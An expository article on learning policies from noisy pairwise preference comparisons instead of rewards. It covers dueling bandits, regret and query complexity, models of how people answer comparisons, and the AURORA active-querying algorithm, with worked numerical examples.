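# Learning a policy from preference comparisons instead of rewards, in contextual bandits and imitation learning

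## The problem of learning to act without seeing a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error. In the standard form, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and looks for the way of acting that collects the most reward. For many tasks, nobody can supply such a number. A diner can easily say which of two dishes tastes better but will struggle to score either one, and the same is true of a reader comparing two lists of search results or two chatbot answers. Preference-based learning uses such comparisons. The agent proposes two actions, an expert says which is better, and the agent has to work out how to act well from many of these answers, some of which are wrong.

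The learner should also ask as few questions as possible, because people's answers take time and cost money. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), the central theoretical work on the subject, notes that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 language model, on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. That is very little compared with the internet-scale text used to train its base model, GPT-3.

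### Contexts, actions and policies

In the running example, a user sends a message to an assistant, and the assistant has three candidate replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the good reply has a value of 0.9, the middling one 0.5 and the poor one 0.2. These numbers are invented, and the assistant never sees them.

The context is whatever the agent observes before it acts, which here is the user's message. Each reply is an action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every context. For example, "always send the shortest reply" is a policy.

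In a contextual bandit, an agent sees a series of contexts and chooses one action in each. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it, and the agent likewise learns only about the actions it tries. Its choices do not affect which context comes next, which makes the bandit the simplest setting for studying how to learn from feedback.

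In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$, a context $x_t$ arrives and the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a set of actions. A policy $\pi$ maps each context $x$ to an action $\pi(x)$, or to a probability for each action. The function $r^*(x,a)$ gives the hidden value of action $a$ in context $x$. In the example, these values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. In a dueling bandit, the agent picks two actions, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and learns only which one won.

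Many tasks take several steps, and there an early action changes what comes later. The usual word for the context is then "state". An episode is one run through the task, such as a whole conversation, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps in it. An action now needs a judgement that includes its consequences, and the value-to-go supplies one: it is the expected total reward from taking an action now and then following a given policy until the episode ends. With steps numbered from 0 to $H-1$ and $r_h$ for the reward at step $h$,

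$$Q_h^{\pi}(x,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_h+r_{h+1}+\dots+r_{H-1}\;\middle|\;x_h=x,\;a_h=a\,\right].$$

The policy's value, $V_h^{\pi}(x)$, is the same expectation when the policy also chooses the action at step $h$. The advantage, $A_h^{\pi}(x,a)=Q_h^{\pi}(x,a)-V_h^{\pi}(x)$, measures how much the agent gains or loses by departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it.

Suppose the good reply is a clarifying question. It earns a reward of 0.1 immediately and leads to another 0.8 in later turns, so its value-to-go is 0.9. Suppose the policy would send the middling reply, whose value-to-go is 0.5. The good reply then has an advantage of 0.4, the middling reply has an advantage of 0, and the poor reply has an advantage of −0.3.

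### Three kinds of feedback

A reward is a number that scores the action the agent took. If the assistant sends the middling reply, it receives 0.5, possibly with some noise, and has to try the other two replies to find out whether 0.5 is the best available. Somebody must also be able to produce the number, which is difficult in web search if clicks serve as the reward. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) explains that people tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant, so a raw count of clicks measures position as well as quality.

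A demonstration records the action an expert takes in a state. Here the expert sends one of the three replies, say the good one, and the assistant sees that choice. The assistant doesn't learn how the other two rank or how much worse they are. If a fallible expert sends the middling reply, the record doesn't show that a better one was available. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on recorded demonstrations to train a model that takes a state as input and outputs the action the expert took there. It needs neither a reward nor an expert on call during training, but its performance depends on how closely the recordings cover the states the agent will later meet.

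A comparison states which of two actions is better in the present context. For example, the assistant shows the expert the good and the middling reply, and the expert picks one. Whoever answers these queries is called the labeller, and in the core theory the labeller is the same expert whose policy the agent is measured against. If the answers were always right, two comparisons would be enough to find the best of three replies, one between any two of them and one between the winner and the third. But error-free answers would be the same if the hidden values were 0.9, 0.89 and 0.88, so they would reveal the order of the replies but not how far apart their values are.

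When the expert's answers are noisy, any one of them may be wrong, so the agent has to ask about similar cases many times. But if the expert hesitates between actions of similar value and is nearly certain when the values are far apart, the frequency of the answers reveals something about the size of the difference. The usual models represent this with a link function, which turns the difference in value between two actions into the probability that the expert prefers one of them. Under such a model, no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of the values. Subtracting 0.2 from the value of every reply, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, leaves the probabilities of the expert's answers unchanged.

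The argument for using comparisons instead of demonstrations is that they are easier for the expert to provide. Sekhari and colleagues consider tasks in which a person would find it hard to name the exact best action but much easier to judge between two. They assume this in their theory and do not measure it in people. The early evidence for it comes from search engines. Yue and Joachims report that experiments recovered reliable preferences from clicks by mixing the results of two ranking methods into one list.

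### Regret and query complexity

The first of the two quantities to keep small is regret, the value lost over all rounds. In the bandit setting the yardstick is the best action for each context. Write $a_t^*$ for that action. When the hidden values exist, the definition that Sekhari and colleagues use amounts to

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big(r^*(x_t,a_t^*)-r^*(x_t,a_t)\big)+\big(r^*(x_t,a_t^*)-r^*(x_t,b_t)\big)\Big].$$

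Both items in a pair count toward regret because, in the applications that motivated the problem, the user sees both. A search engine comparing two ranking methods shows a mixture of their results, so a bad method makes the page worse even when the other is excellent. The same holds for an assistant that shows two replies and asks which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) describes the pair for language models as the two responses shown to the user, and defines a round's regret as the value of the best item minus the average value of the pair.

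Some researchers sum the regret over the pair and others average it, but the two differ only by a factor of two, so regret grows at the same rate. Weak regret is more lenient and counts only the better member of the pair. These definitions give the following one-round losses for the three replies, calculated from the invented values.

| Pair shown to the user | Sum of both losses | Average loss | Weak regret |
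|---|---|---|---|
| good and good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good and middling | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| good and poor | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |
| middling and middling | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| middling and poor | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| poor and poor | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under weak regret, an assistant could show the good reply beside the poor one forever and incur no regret. Counting the regret of both replies prevents this, but it also means that gathering information adds regret. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) observe in their survey, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, that a round's regret is zero when the agent compares the best action with itself, which means that it has stopped gathering information and committed to that action. Only comparisons between different actions give information, and if the best action is unique, at least one of the two is not the best, so every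 informative comparison adds some regret. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, playing the best action adds no regret and still yields a new observation of its reward.

Query complexity, the second quantity, is the number of comparison queries a method makes. In the setting of Sekhari and colleagues, the agent decides in each round whether to query. If it does not, it still chooses a pair of actions, possibly the same action twice, but receives no answer. The query complexity is $\sum_{t=1}^{T} Z_t$, where $Z_t=1$ if the agent queries in round $t$ and $Z_t=0$ otherwise.

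It is easy to keep either regret or the number of queries low if the other does not matter. Suppose the same message arrives 100 times. An assistant that always sends the middling reply makes no queries and has a regret of 80. One that compares the good reply with the middling one in every round makes 100 queries and has a regret of 40. A third compares good with middling 20 times and good with poor 10 times, then sends only the good reply. It makes 30 queries and has a regret of 15. The third assistant's difficulty is knowing when 30 answers are enough.

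For tasks of several steps the yardstick changes. The agent can carry out only one action at each step, and after a query Sekhari and colleagues have it pick one of the compared two at random. Regret is then the shortfall against the expert's policy $\pi_e$, summed over $T$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V_0^{\pi_e}(x_{t,0})-V_0^{\pi_t}(x_{t,0})\Big),$$

where $x_{t,0}$ is the first state of episode $t$ and $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy in that episode. This regret can fall below zero, since nothing guarantees that the expert is the best possible actor.

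Regret can be defined by a reward that the agent never sees, because researchers use regret to evaluate the agent and the agent does not observe it. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues class the dueling bandit as a partial monitoring problem, in which regret is defined by a loss that the learner never receives. Researchers can then prove a bound on regret that holds for every set of hidden values satisfying the assumptions. Regret, like the comparisons themselves, depends only on differences in value. Subtracting 0.2 from the value of every reply changes neither the expert's answers nor any entry in the table, so the agent does not need to know the absolute level of the values, which is the one thing that comparisons cannot reveal.

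In experiments, researchers can construct the hidden values themselves. Yue and Joachims simulated search users from a Microsoft dataset with relevance labels, computed a value for each ranking from the labels, and gave their algorithm only the winner of each comparison between two rankings. With real users, nobody can compute regret exactly, but Yue and colleagues interpret it as the share of users who would have preferred the best option to a randomly picked member of the pair.

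### Origins

Yue and Joachims introduced the dueling bandit in 2009 to tune search engines. Their algorithm compares the current ranking method with a slightly altered one and takes a small step towards the altered one if it wins. They proved that if the comparison results depend on a smooth hidden value function with a single peak, regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

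*The K-armed dueling bandits problem* (2012), the journal version of work by Yue and colleagues, considers a fixed list of $K$ options and proves regret bounds that are optimal up to a constant factor. Their method finds a winner and then commits to it, and it must be given the number of rounds in advance. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, Zoghi and co-workers removed that requirement in 2014.

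Reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea at about the same time. Sekhari and colleagues cite 2012 work by Fürnkranz and co-workers on action preferences, in which an expert compares single actions in a state rather than whole courses of action. In chess commentary, for example, annotators mark one move as better than another without saying by how many points.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, added context, so that the best action could differ from user to user. They also questioned whether a best action exists, since a population can prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, even when each person in it is consistent. Their solution is the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that always exists and wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. They relaxed Yue and Joachims's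 assumptions and improved on the earlier pair's regret bound. However, their simplest algorithm needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies, which is usually enormous, and the other two avoid this only by using a separate classification routine. In 2022 Saha and Krishnamurthy gave an efficient method with the best possible worst-case regret, but it requires a comparison in every round.

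The 2023 paper by Sekhari and colleagues let the learner decide whether to ask for a comparison. Their algorithm for contextual bandits, AURORA, queries the expert only while more than one action could still be the best, and a second algorithm runs one copy of AURORA for each step of a longer task. This brought active querying by comparison into imitation learning, which had mostly relied on demonstrations. The trade-off is that the method is less general than the 2015 work, because it assumes that preferences are never circular.

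Later work has improved the regret bounds. When one action is far better than another, the expert's answer is almost certain in advance, so the agent learns very little from it. Because of this effect, called saturation, older regret bounds can grow exponentially with the range of the hidden values. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, remove that growth from the main term of the bound for broad classes of value functions. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning from rewards. Both algorithms collect an answer in every round, so they do not reduce the number of queries.

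## Writing the question and modelling the answers

The agent's designer must first decide what the labeller will compare and what "better" means, then choose a model of how hidden values produce noisy answers. The model has to match the wording of the question. If the agent treats the answers as responses to a different question, it will learn the wrong policy however many answers it collects.

### Actions, states or whole trajectories

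Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, sort comparison queries by whether the labeller compares two actions in the same state, two states, or two trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

Comparing actions simplifies the agent's task but makes the labeller's harder. If the answers take long-term consequences into account, the agent only has to pick the preferred action in each state and generalise to states it has not asked about. But the labeller has to foresee those consequences. For example, a chess annotator has to work out what follows from each of two moves to say which is better.

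Comparing states is slightly easier for the labeller than comparing actions, but the labeller still has to estimate how things will go from each state. To act on the answers, the agent also needs to know which actions lead to which states.

Trajectories are the easiest to judge, because the labeller can see how everything turned out. Wirth and colleagues found that they were the most widely used type. But they are harder for the agent to learn from, because it has to work out which of the many actions in a conversation made it better. This temporal credit assignment problem is worse when the two trajectories start in different states, since the labeller may prefer one only because it started in a better state. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022)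 later proposed a model that takes the value of the starting state into account.

Sekhari and colleagues use comparisons between actions. Because each answer concerns a single decision, the agent doesn't have to work out which of several decisions led to the preference, and it can choose in each state whether to ask for a comparison.

### Four readings of "which is better"

In a one-step problem, the better action is the one with the higher value, but in a multi-step task, "which reply is better?" can mean at least four things.

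As before, the good reply is a clarifying question. Suppose now that the middling reply starts a long repair procedure and the poor reply is a quick guess that ends the conversation. The expert habitually starts the procedure but abandons it halfway, though someone who finished it would do very well. The table gives invented values for this case.

| Reply | Reward now | Total if the expert carries on | Total if all later actions are optimal | Expert's own choice |
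|---|---|---|---|---|
| good (clarifying question) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| middling (repair procedure) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | ✓ |
| poor (quick guess) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

A labeller who judges by immediate reward will prefer the quick guess, and the agent will learn a short-sighted policy. The agent cannot easily fix this by planning ahead. Wirth and colleagues point out that short-term comparisons hold only for the state in which the labeller made them, so the agent cannot use them to judge whether a small loss now is worth a gain in a later state.

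In the core theory, the labeller judges each action by what would happen if the expert took over afterwards. In the notation of the previous section, the labeller compares $Q_h^{\pi_e}(x,a)$ with $Q_h^{\pi_e}(x,b)$, where $\pi_e$ is the expert's policy. The labeller therefore needs to know only how the expert would continue, not how a perfect actor would. The agent can still outperform the expert, because it learns to ask the clarifying question, which is better than what the expert would have done.

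The continuation can follow a policy other than the expert's. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) derived action preferences from roll-outs, sample runs that start with a given action and then follow a given policy. Wirth and colleagues explain that a labeller can look at these runs instead of imagining what would happen next.

Under the third reading, the labeller assumes that every later action will be optimal, and the agent learns the optimal policy, which is to start the repair procedure and finish it. This reading can lead to the best performance, but the labeller has to know what optimal behaviour looks like. It is also risky while the agent is still learning. An agent that starts the procedure and then abandons it, as the expert does, gets 0.5, whereas it would have got 0.9 by asking the clarifying question and then continuing as the expert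 does.

Asking "which would you do yourself?" trains the agent to copy the expert, so it will start the procedure, abandon it and collect 0.5. The question also makes little sense for some pairs. If the expert would never send either the clarifying question or the quick guess, the expert's behaviour doesn't show which is better.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer can assume only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero, they can find good actions, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much each action is worth. The observer can recover these values, up to a fixed total, if the person chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated value and those estimates become accurate. The study concerns observed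 actions, not answers to queries, but it suggests that an observer can learn the size of a difference in value from a person's choices only when that size affects how often the person picks the better action.

### How people answer

Knox and colleagues tested two models of how people compare segments, which are short stretches of a trajectory. The partial return model, the usual one in research on learning rewards from human feedback, assumes that people prefer the segment containing more reward. The regret model assumes that they prefer the segment that departs less from optimal behaviour. "Regret" here is a property of a segment $\sigma$ and not the learner's total loss:

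$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\Big(V^*(x_t)-Q^*(x_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the value and value-to-go under optimal behaviour. For a segment of one action, partial return is the immediate reward, so the first model matches the first reading of the question and the second model matches the third.

Suppose each step in a maze has a reward of −1, and one path goes two steps towards the exit while another goes two steps away from it. Both paths have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts no preference between them, whereas the regret model predicts a preference for the path towards the exit.

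The experiment used a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for an ordinary move. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules, practised driving the van and compared 40 to 50 pairs of paths. Knox and colleagues removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

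The average log loss on answers held back from fitting, where lower is better, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the answers people actually gave. The regret model was better, but people's answers remained hard to predict. When there were few answers to learn from, reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model. With larger sets of answers, reward functions learned with either model always led to near-optimal driving.

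Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, then tested whether a designer can change how people answer. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group they tried to push towards one of the two models. The table shows whether the answers moved towards the intended model.

| What the researchers changed | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
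|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant score for each path (39 to 43 people per group) | yes, p < 0.01 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Trained people to calculate the score (10 per group) | yes, p < 0.01 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another (10 per group) | yes, p < 0.01 | no |
| Changed only the question (9 per group) | slightly, p < 0.05 | not significantly |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

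Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the wording experiment in a game where tunnels sent the van to a random place. A good decision could therefore have a bad outcome, so they could test whether people judged decisions or outcomes. The 2022 experiment could not test this because its game involved no chance. They wrote the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to outcomes, but it moved answers significantly towards judging decisions. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. Each group had about ten people, so the experiments could easily have missed small effects, but they give a designer little reason to trust that people will understand a phrase as intended.

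Even without training, people tended to answer as the regret model predicts. In the experiment with two games, the regret model fitted the untrained control group better than the partial return model fitted people trained in partial return. This is evidence against reading ordinary answers as judgements of immediate reward.

This evidence is weaker for the reading used in the core theory. Both studies calculated long-term value by assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, and both used paths instead of single actions. They do not show whether people imagine a perfect actor carrying on or someone like themselves. A designer who needs the second reading should probably describe the continuation in the question and train labellers to use it, or show them sample continuations. Labellers may also have aims of their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and co-workers in which annotators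 changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them.

### Turning values into probabilities

Once the question has a fixed meaning, the model of the answers is short. Sekhari and colleagues assume a preference function $f^*(x,a,b)$, between −1 and 1, which is positive when $a$ is better than $b$ in context $x$. The probability of each answer is

$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x)=\phi\big(f^*(x,a,b)\big).$$

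The link function $\phi$ satisfies $\phi(d)+\phi(-d)=1$, so actions of equal value each win half the time. In a one-step problem, $f^*(x,a,b)$ is usually the difference in hidden value, $r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,b)$. In a multi-step task, it is the difference in value-to-go under the expert's policy.

The linear link is $\phi(d)=(d+1)/2$. Each extra 0.1 of difference adds 0.05 to the probability. The logistic link is

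$$\phi(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

and combined with differences in value it gives the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the common choice for learning rewards from human comparisons. For the three replies in the one-step example, with values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the two links give these probabilities that the better reply wins. The last column repeats the logistic calculation after multiplying the values by 5.

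| Pair | Difference | Linear | Logistic | Logistic, values × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good and middling | 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.599 | 0.881 |
| middling and poor | 0.3 | 0.650 | 0.574 | 0.818 |
| good and poor | 0.7 | 0.850 | 0.668 | 0.971 |

Under the logistic link, the scale of the values affects how reliably the modelled expert picks the better action. If all values lie between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1, so the better action wins at most 73.1% of the time, which describes a very unreliable expert. Scaling the values up makes the expert more decisive, until the answers become so predictable that the link saturates.

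To learn from the answers, the agent needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a predicted difference $d$ fits an answer $y$. Here $y=1$ if the expert preferred the first action and $y=-1$ otherwise. Sekhari and colleagues derive the loss from the link. They take a convex function $\Phi$ whose slope is $\phi$ and define

$$\ell_\phi(d,y)=\Phi(d)-\frac{d(y+1)}{2}.$$

For the linear link, this works out as the squared loss, $(d-y)^2/4$. For the logistic link, it is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yd})$.

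If the expert prefers the first action with probability $p$, the average loss is $\Phi(d)-dp$, and its slope in $d$ is $\phi(d)-p$. The average loss is therefore lowest when $d$ is the true difference, where $\phi(d)=p$.

For the good and middling replies, the linear link gives $p = 0.7$. Predicting the correct difference of 0.4 gives an average squared loss of 0.21. Predicting no difference gives 0.25, and predicting the maximum difference of 1 gives 0.30, so overconfidence leads to a higher loss here than predicting no difference. Individual answers will often contradict a correct prediction, but over many answers it has the lowest average loss.

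A wrong link distorts the sizes of the differences. If the expert picks the good reply over the middling one 60% of the time, the linear link implies a difference of 0.2 and the logistic link about 0.41. Both imply that the good reply is better, because both links exceed one half exactly when the difference is positive. So with many answers about a single pair, the choice of link does not affect which action wins. It matters more when the agent uses answers about some pairs to predict answers about others.

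### What the assumptions buy

Sekhari and colleagues make three assumptions about the preference function. The first, often called realisability, is that the true function is in the learner's function class, the set of candidate preference functions it considers. The learner can then discard candidates that fit the answers badly, with little risk of discarding the true function.

The assumption can fail if the link is poorly chosen. Suppose the expert follows the last column of the table but the learner uses the linear link. The observed frequencies then imply a difference of 0.76 between good and middling, 0.64 between middling and poor, and 0.94 between good and poor. No three values fit, because the first two differences add up to 1.40 rather than 0.94. A class that contains only differences in value therefore excludes the function the learner needs. The theory does not require preferences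 to be differences in value, so a broader class could include this function, but it would generally take more answers to narrow down.

The second assumption is antisymmetry, $f(x,a,b)=-f(x,b,a)$. Swapping the two actions reverses the sign but doesn't change which one is preferred, and an action compared with itself scores zero. The agent therefore learns about both orders of presentation from one answer. The assumption fails if a labeller favours whichever action appears first, which is one of several ways real answers can break the model.

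The third assumption is transitivity: if $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, then $a$ beats $c$, where "beats" means that $f$ is positive. Transitivity guarantees that every context has a best action, which Sekhari and colleagues state as a lemma. The proof is short when the set of actions is finite.

Let $a$ be an action that beats the most others. Suppose some action $b$ beats $a$. By transitivity, $b$ beats every action that $a$ beats. It also beats $a$ itself, so it beats more actions than $a$ does, which contradicts the choice of $a$. Therefore no action beats $a$, and by antisymmetry $f(x,a,b)\ge 0$ for every $b$.

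Transitivity rules out the circular preferences that Dudík and colleagues allowed for. Any preference function built from differences in value is transitive, because if one value exceeds a second and the second exceeds a third, the first exceeds the third.

The model also assumes that the labeller can always choose, which Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) question in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. When one way of driving is faster and another is safer, a sensible expert may decline to rank them. Researchers commonly discard such answers, and both studies of the delivery game excluded "can't tell" answers.

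Drago and colleagues instead give each option a separate value for each objective and let the expert answer that two options are incomparable. In their model, this answer becomes more likely as the objectives conflict more. This makes learning harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for very large differences has a convex loss for every answer, so a learner may settle on a poor fit. There may also be no single best action, only a set of actions that no other action improves on in every objective.

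### What comparisons can identify

When preferences depend only on differences in value, comparisons determine the values of actions in a context only up to an added constant. The agent can choose an action without knowing the constant, because adding the same amount to every value leaves their order unchanged. Sekhari and colleagues make the same point about tasks with several steps, where the agent can identify the action with the highest value-to-go under the expert's policy without learning that value.

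The constant can differ between contexts, which limits how the agent can use the scores. Suppose the best reply to one message is worth 0.9 and the best reply to another is worth 0.3. The learner may score both 0, and comparisons within each context will never correct this. The agent will still choose well in both cases, but it cannot use the scores to determine which conversation is going better, or add scores from different states and treat the sum as a total reward.

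Even adding the same constant to every state's score can change the best policy if the agent treats the scores as rewards and the length of the task can vary. Knox and colleagues give the example of a maze in which each step has a reward of -1. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the exit forever. This change doesn't affect the probabilities of comparisons between equally long segments under the partial return model, but it does under the regret model, because regret depends on which actions are optimal.

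If people answer according to regret, the scores that explain their answers are optimal advantages, which already account for future rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a designer assumes that people answer according to partial return and so treats these scores as rewards. An agent that picks the action with the highest optimal advantage in each state acts optimally without adding up scores over later steps.

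Noise in the answers helps with some questions and is unnecessary for others. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9. A labeller who compares outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss third in both cases, so the answers don't show whether the risk is worth taking. A labeller who compares the two actions by expected value prefers the risky one in the first case and the safe one in the second, so one error-free answer is enough to tell which is better. When chance affects the result, labellers should therefore compare the actions themselves, before seeing how they turned out.

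## Choosing which actions to compare and when to stop asking

In every round, the agent decides whether to ask the expert and which two actions to show. An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. AURORA, the contextual bandit algorithm from 2023, turns this idea into a test that the agent can compute. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues describe the procedure in the conference version of *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*.

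### Deciding whether to ask

AURORA uses an online regression oracle, a learning routine that predicts each answer in turn. At round $t$, the oracle supplies a preference function $f_t$, which estimates how much better one action is than another in any context. After a query, the oracle uses the answer to produce a new function, $f_{t+1}$. If the agent doesn't query, the function stays the same.

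Sekhari and colleagues take the oracle as given and assume that its total loss exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most $\Upsilon$, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For a finite class, $\Upsilon$ is of the order of the logarithm of the number of functions, so going from four functions to a million multiplies it by only about ten.

A single prediction does not show how wrong it might be, so the agent also keeps a version space $\mathcal{F}_t$, the set of functions still consistent with the answers. For each earlier query $s$, write $d_s(f)$ for the difference that a function $f$ predicts between the two actions compared, and $\hat d_s$ for the oracle's own prediction at the time. The function $f$ stays in the version space as long as

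$$\sum_{\text{earlier queries } s}\big(d_s(f)-\hat d_s\big)^2\le\beta,$$

which means that its predictions for the judged pairs have stayed close to the oracle's.

Measuring the distance to the oracle's predictions instead of the answers keeps the noise out of the sum. An answer is always 1 or −1. If the true difference is 0.4, even the true function misses every answer by 0.6 or 1.4, and under the linear link its average squared miss is 0.84 however long the agent learns. Its squared distance from the oracle's predictions adds up to a limited total, because the oracle's excess loss is limited. The threshold $\beta$ is a bound on that total:

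$$\beta=\frac{4\Upsilon}{\alpha}+\frac{16+24\alpha}{\alpha^2}\log\frac{4\log T}{\delta},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how strongly the loss curves and $\delta$ is the risk of failure that the designer accepts. With this threshold, the true function stays in the version space in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The candidates are the actions that at least one function in the version space ranks best in the current context. If there is more than one candidate, the agent asks for a comparison. If there is only one, it must be the best action, since the true function is still in the version space and also ranks it best, so the agent plays it twice without asking. This is safe only if the function class and the model of the answers are right.

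### An example with four functions

Suppose the function class contains only four value functions for the three replies, and A is the true one. The example uses invented values of 100 rounds and $\beta = 0.75$, and assumes for simplicity that the oracle already predicts every difference correctly. The last two columns give each function's total squared distance from the oracle's predictions after one and two comparisons of the good reply with the middling one.

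| Function | Good | Middling | Poor | Ranked best | Good minus middling | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | good | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | middling | −0.4 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | good | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | poor | −0.3 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

At the start, all three replies are candidates. After two comparisons, functions B and D have both passed 0.75 and drop out. The good reply is best under both remaining functions, A and C, so the agent stops asking. Under A, the middling reply is still better than the poor one by 0.3, while under C the poor one is better by 0.2. The agent has learned the policy but not the reward, so if the good reply became unavailable, it could not determine which of the other two to send.

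If the agent had instead compared the good reply with the poor one first, it would have eliminated D immediately, because D predicts a difference of −0.7 where the oracle predicts 0.7. No remaining function would then rank the poor reply best, so the agent would stop showing it and compare only the good and middling replies. One such comparison would bring B's total to 0.80 and eliminate B too.

The agent stops asking about this message, but it would ask again about another message if A and C ranked different replies best for it. Each function covers every context, so B and D stay ruled out for all messages.

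The threshold in the theorem is far larger than 0.75. For the squared loss, Sekhari and colleagues give $\alpha=1/4$. With 100 rounds and a 5% risk of failure, the second term of $\beta$ alone is about 2,080. Two functions can differ by at most 2 on any pair, so 100 comparisons add at most 400 to a function's total, which is too little to remove any function. But $\beta$ grows slowly with the length of the run. For a million rounds the same term is about 2,470, and removing D would take roughly 5,000 comparisons of the good and middling replies. The guarantee is therefore useful for long runs, but in a short run a designer would have to choose a smaller threshold, which the theorem does not cover.

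### Which pair to show

When the agent does ask, it first computes the width of the version space, the largest disagreement between any two remaining functions about any two candidates:

$$w_t=\sup_{a,b\in\mathcal{A}_t}\ \sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal{F}_t}\big(f(x_t,a,b)-f'(x_t,a,b)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the candidate set. At the start of the example the width is 1.4, because the good reply is better than the poor one by 0.7 under A and worse by 0.7 under D.

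The agent cannot see its regret, but the width gives it an upper limit. Let $a^*$ be the best action and $a$ any candidate. Some function $f$ in the version space ranks $a$ best, so $f(x_t,a^*,a)\le 0$. The loss from showing $a$ is $f^*(x_t,a^*,a)$. Subtracting a number that is zero or negative cannot make it smaller, so

$$f^*(x_t,a^*,a)\le f^*(x_t,a^*,a)-f(x_t,a^*,a)\le w_t.$$

The same argument shows that the width is at least the gap $\Delta$ whenever two or more candidates remain. This lower bound later limits the number of queries.

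The agent adds up the widths from every round in which it has asked. A switch, $\lambda_t$, is 0 while this total is below $\sqrt{KT/\beta}$, where $K$ is the number of actions, and 1 from then on. In the example, the limit is $\sqrt{3\times100/0.75}=20$. If the width stayed at 1.4, the total would pass this limit on the 15th query.

While the switch is 0, the agent can afford to explore freely, because its regret cannot yet be large. It draws both actions independently, with equal probability for every candidate. Once the switch is 1, it favours actions with high estimated values. When preferences come from hidden values, the method is inverse gap weighting. Let $r_t$ be the value function behind the oracle's prediction and $\hat a$ the action it ranks best. Every other action gets the probability

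$$p_t(a)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma_t\big(r_t(x_t,\hat a)-r_t(x_t,a)\big)},$$

and $\hat a$ gets the rest. AURORA sets $\gamma_t=\sqrt{KT/\beta}$, the same number as the limit for the switch, so in the example $\gamma_t=20$. If the estimated values are correct and all three replies are still candidates, the middling reply gets $1/(3+20\times0.4)=1/11$ and the poor one $1/(3+20\times0.7)=1/17$.

| | Equal probabilities | Inverse gap weighting, γ = 20 |
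|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 0.333 | 0.850 |
| Middling reply | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| Poor reply | 0.333 | 0.059 |
| Chance that the two replies differ | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Average regret per query, both replies counted | 0.733 | 0.155 |

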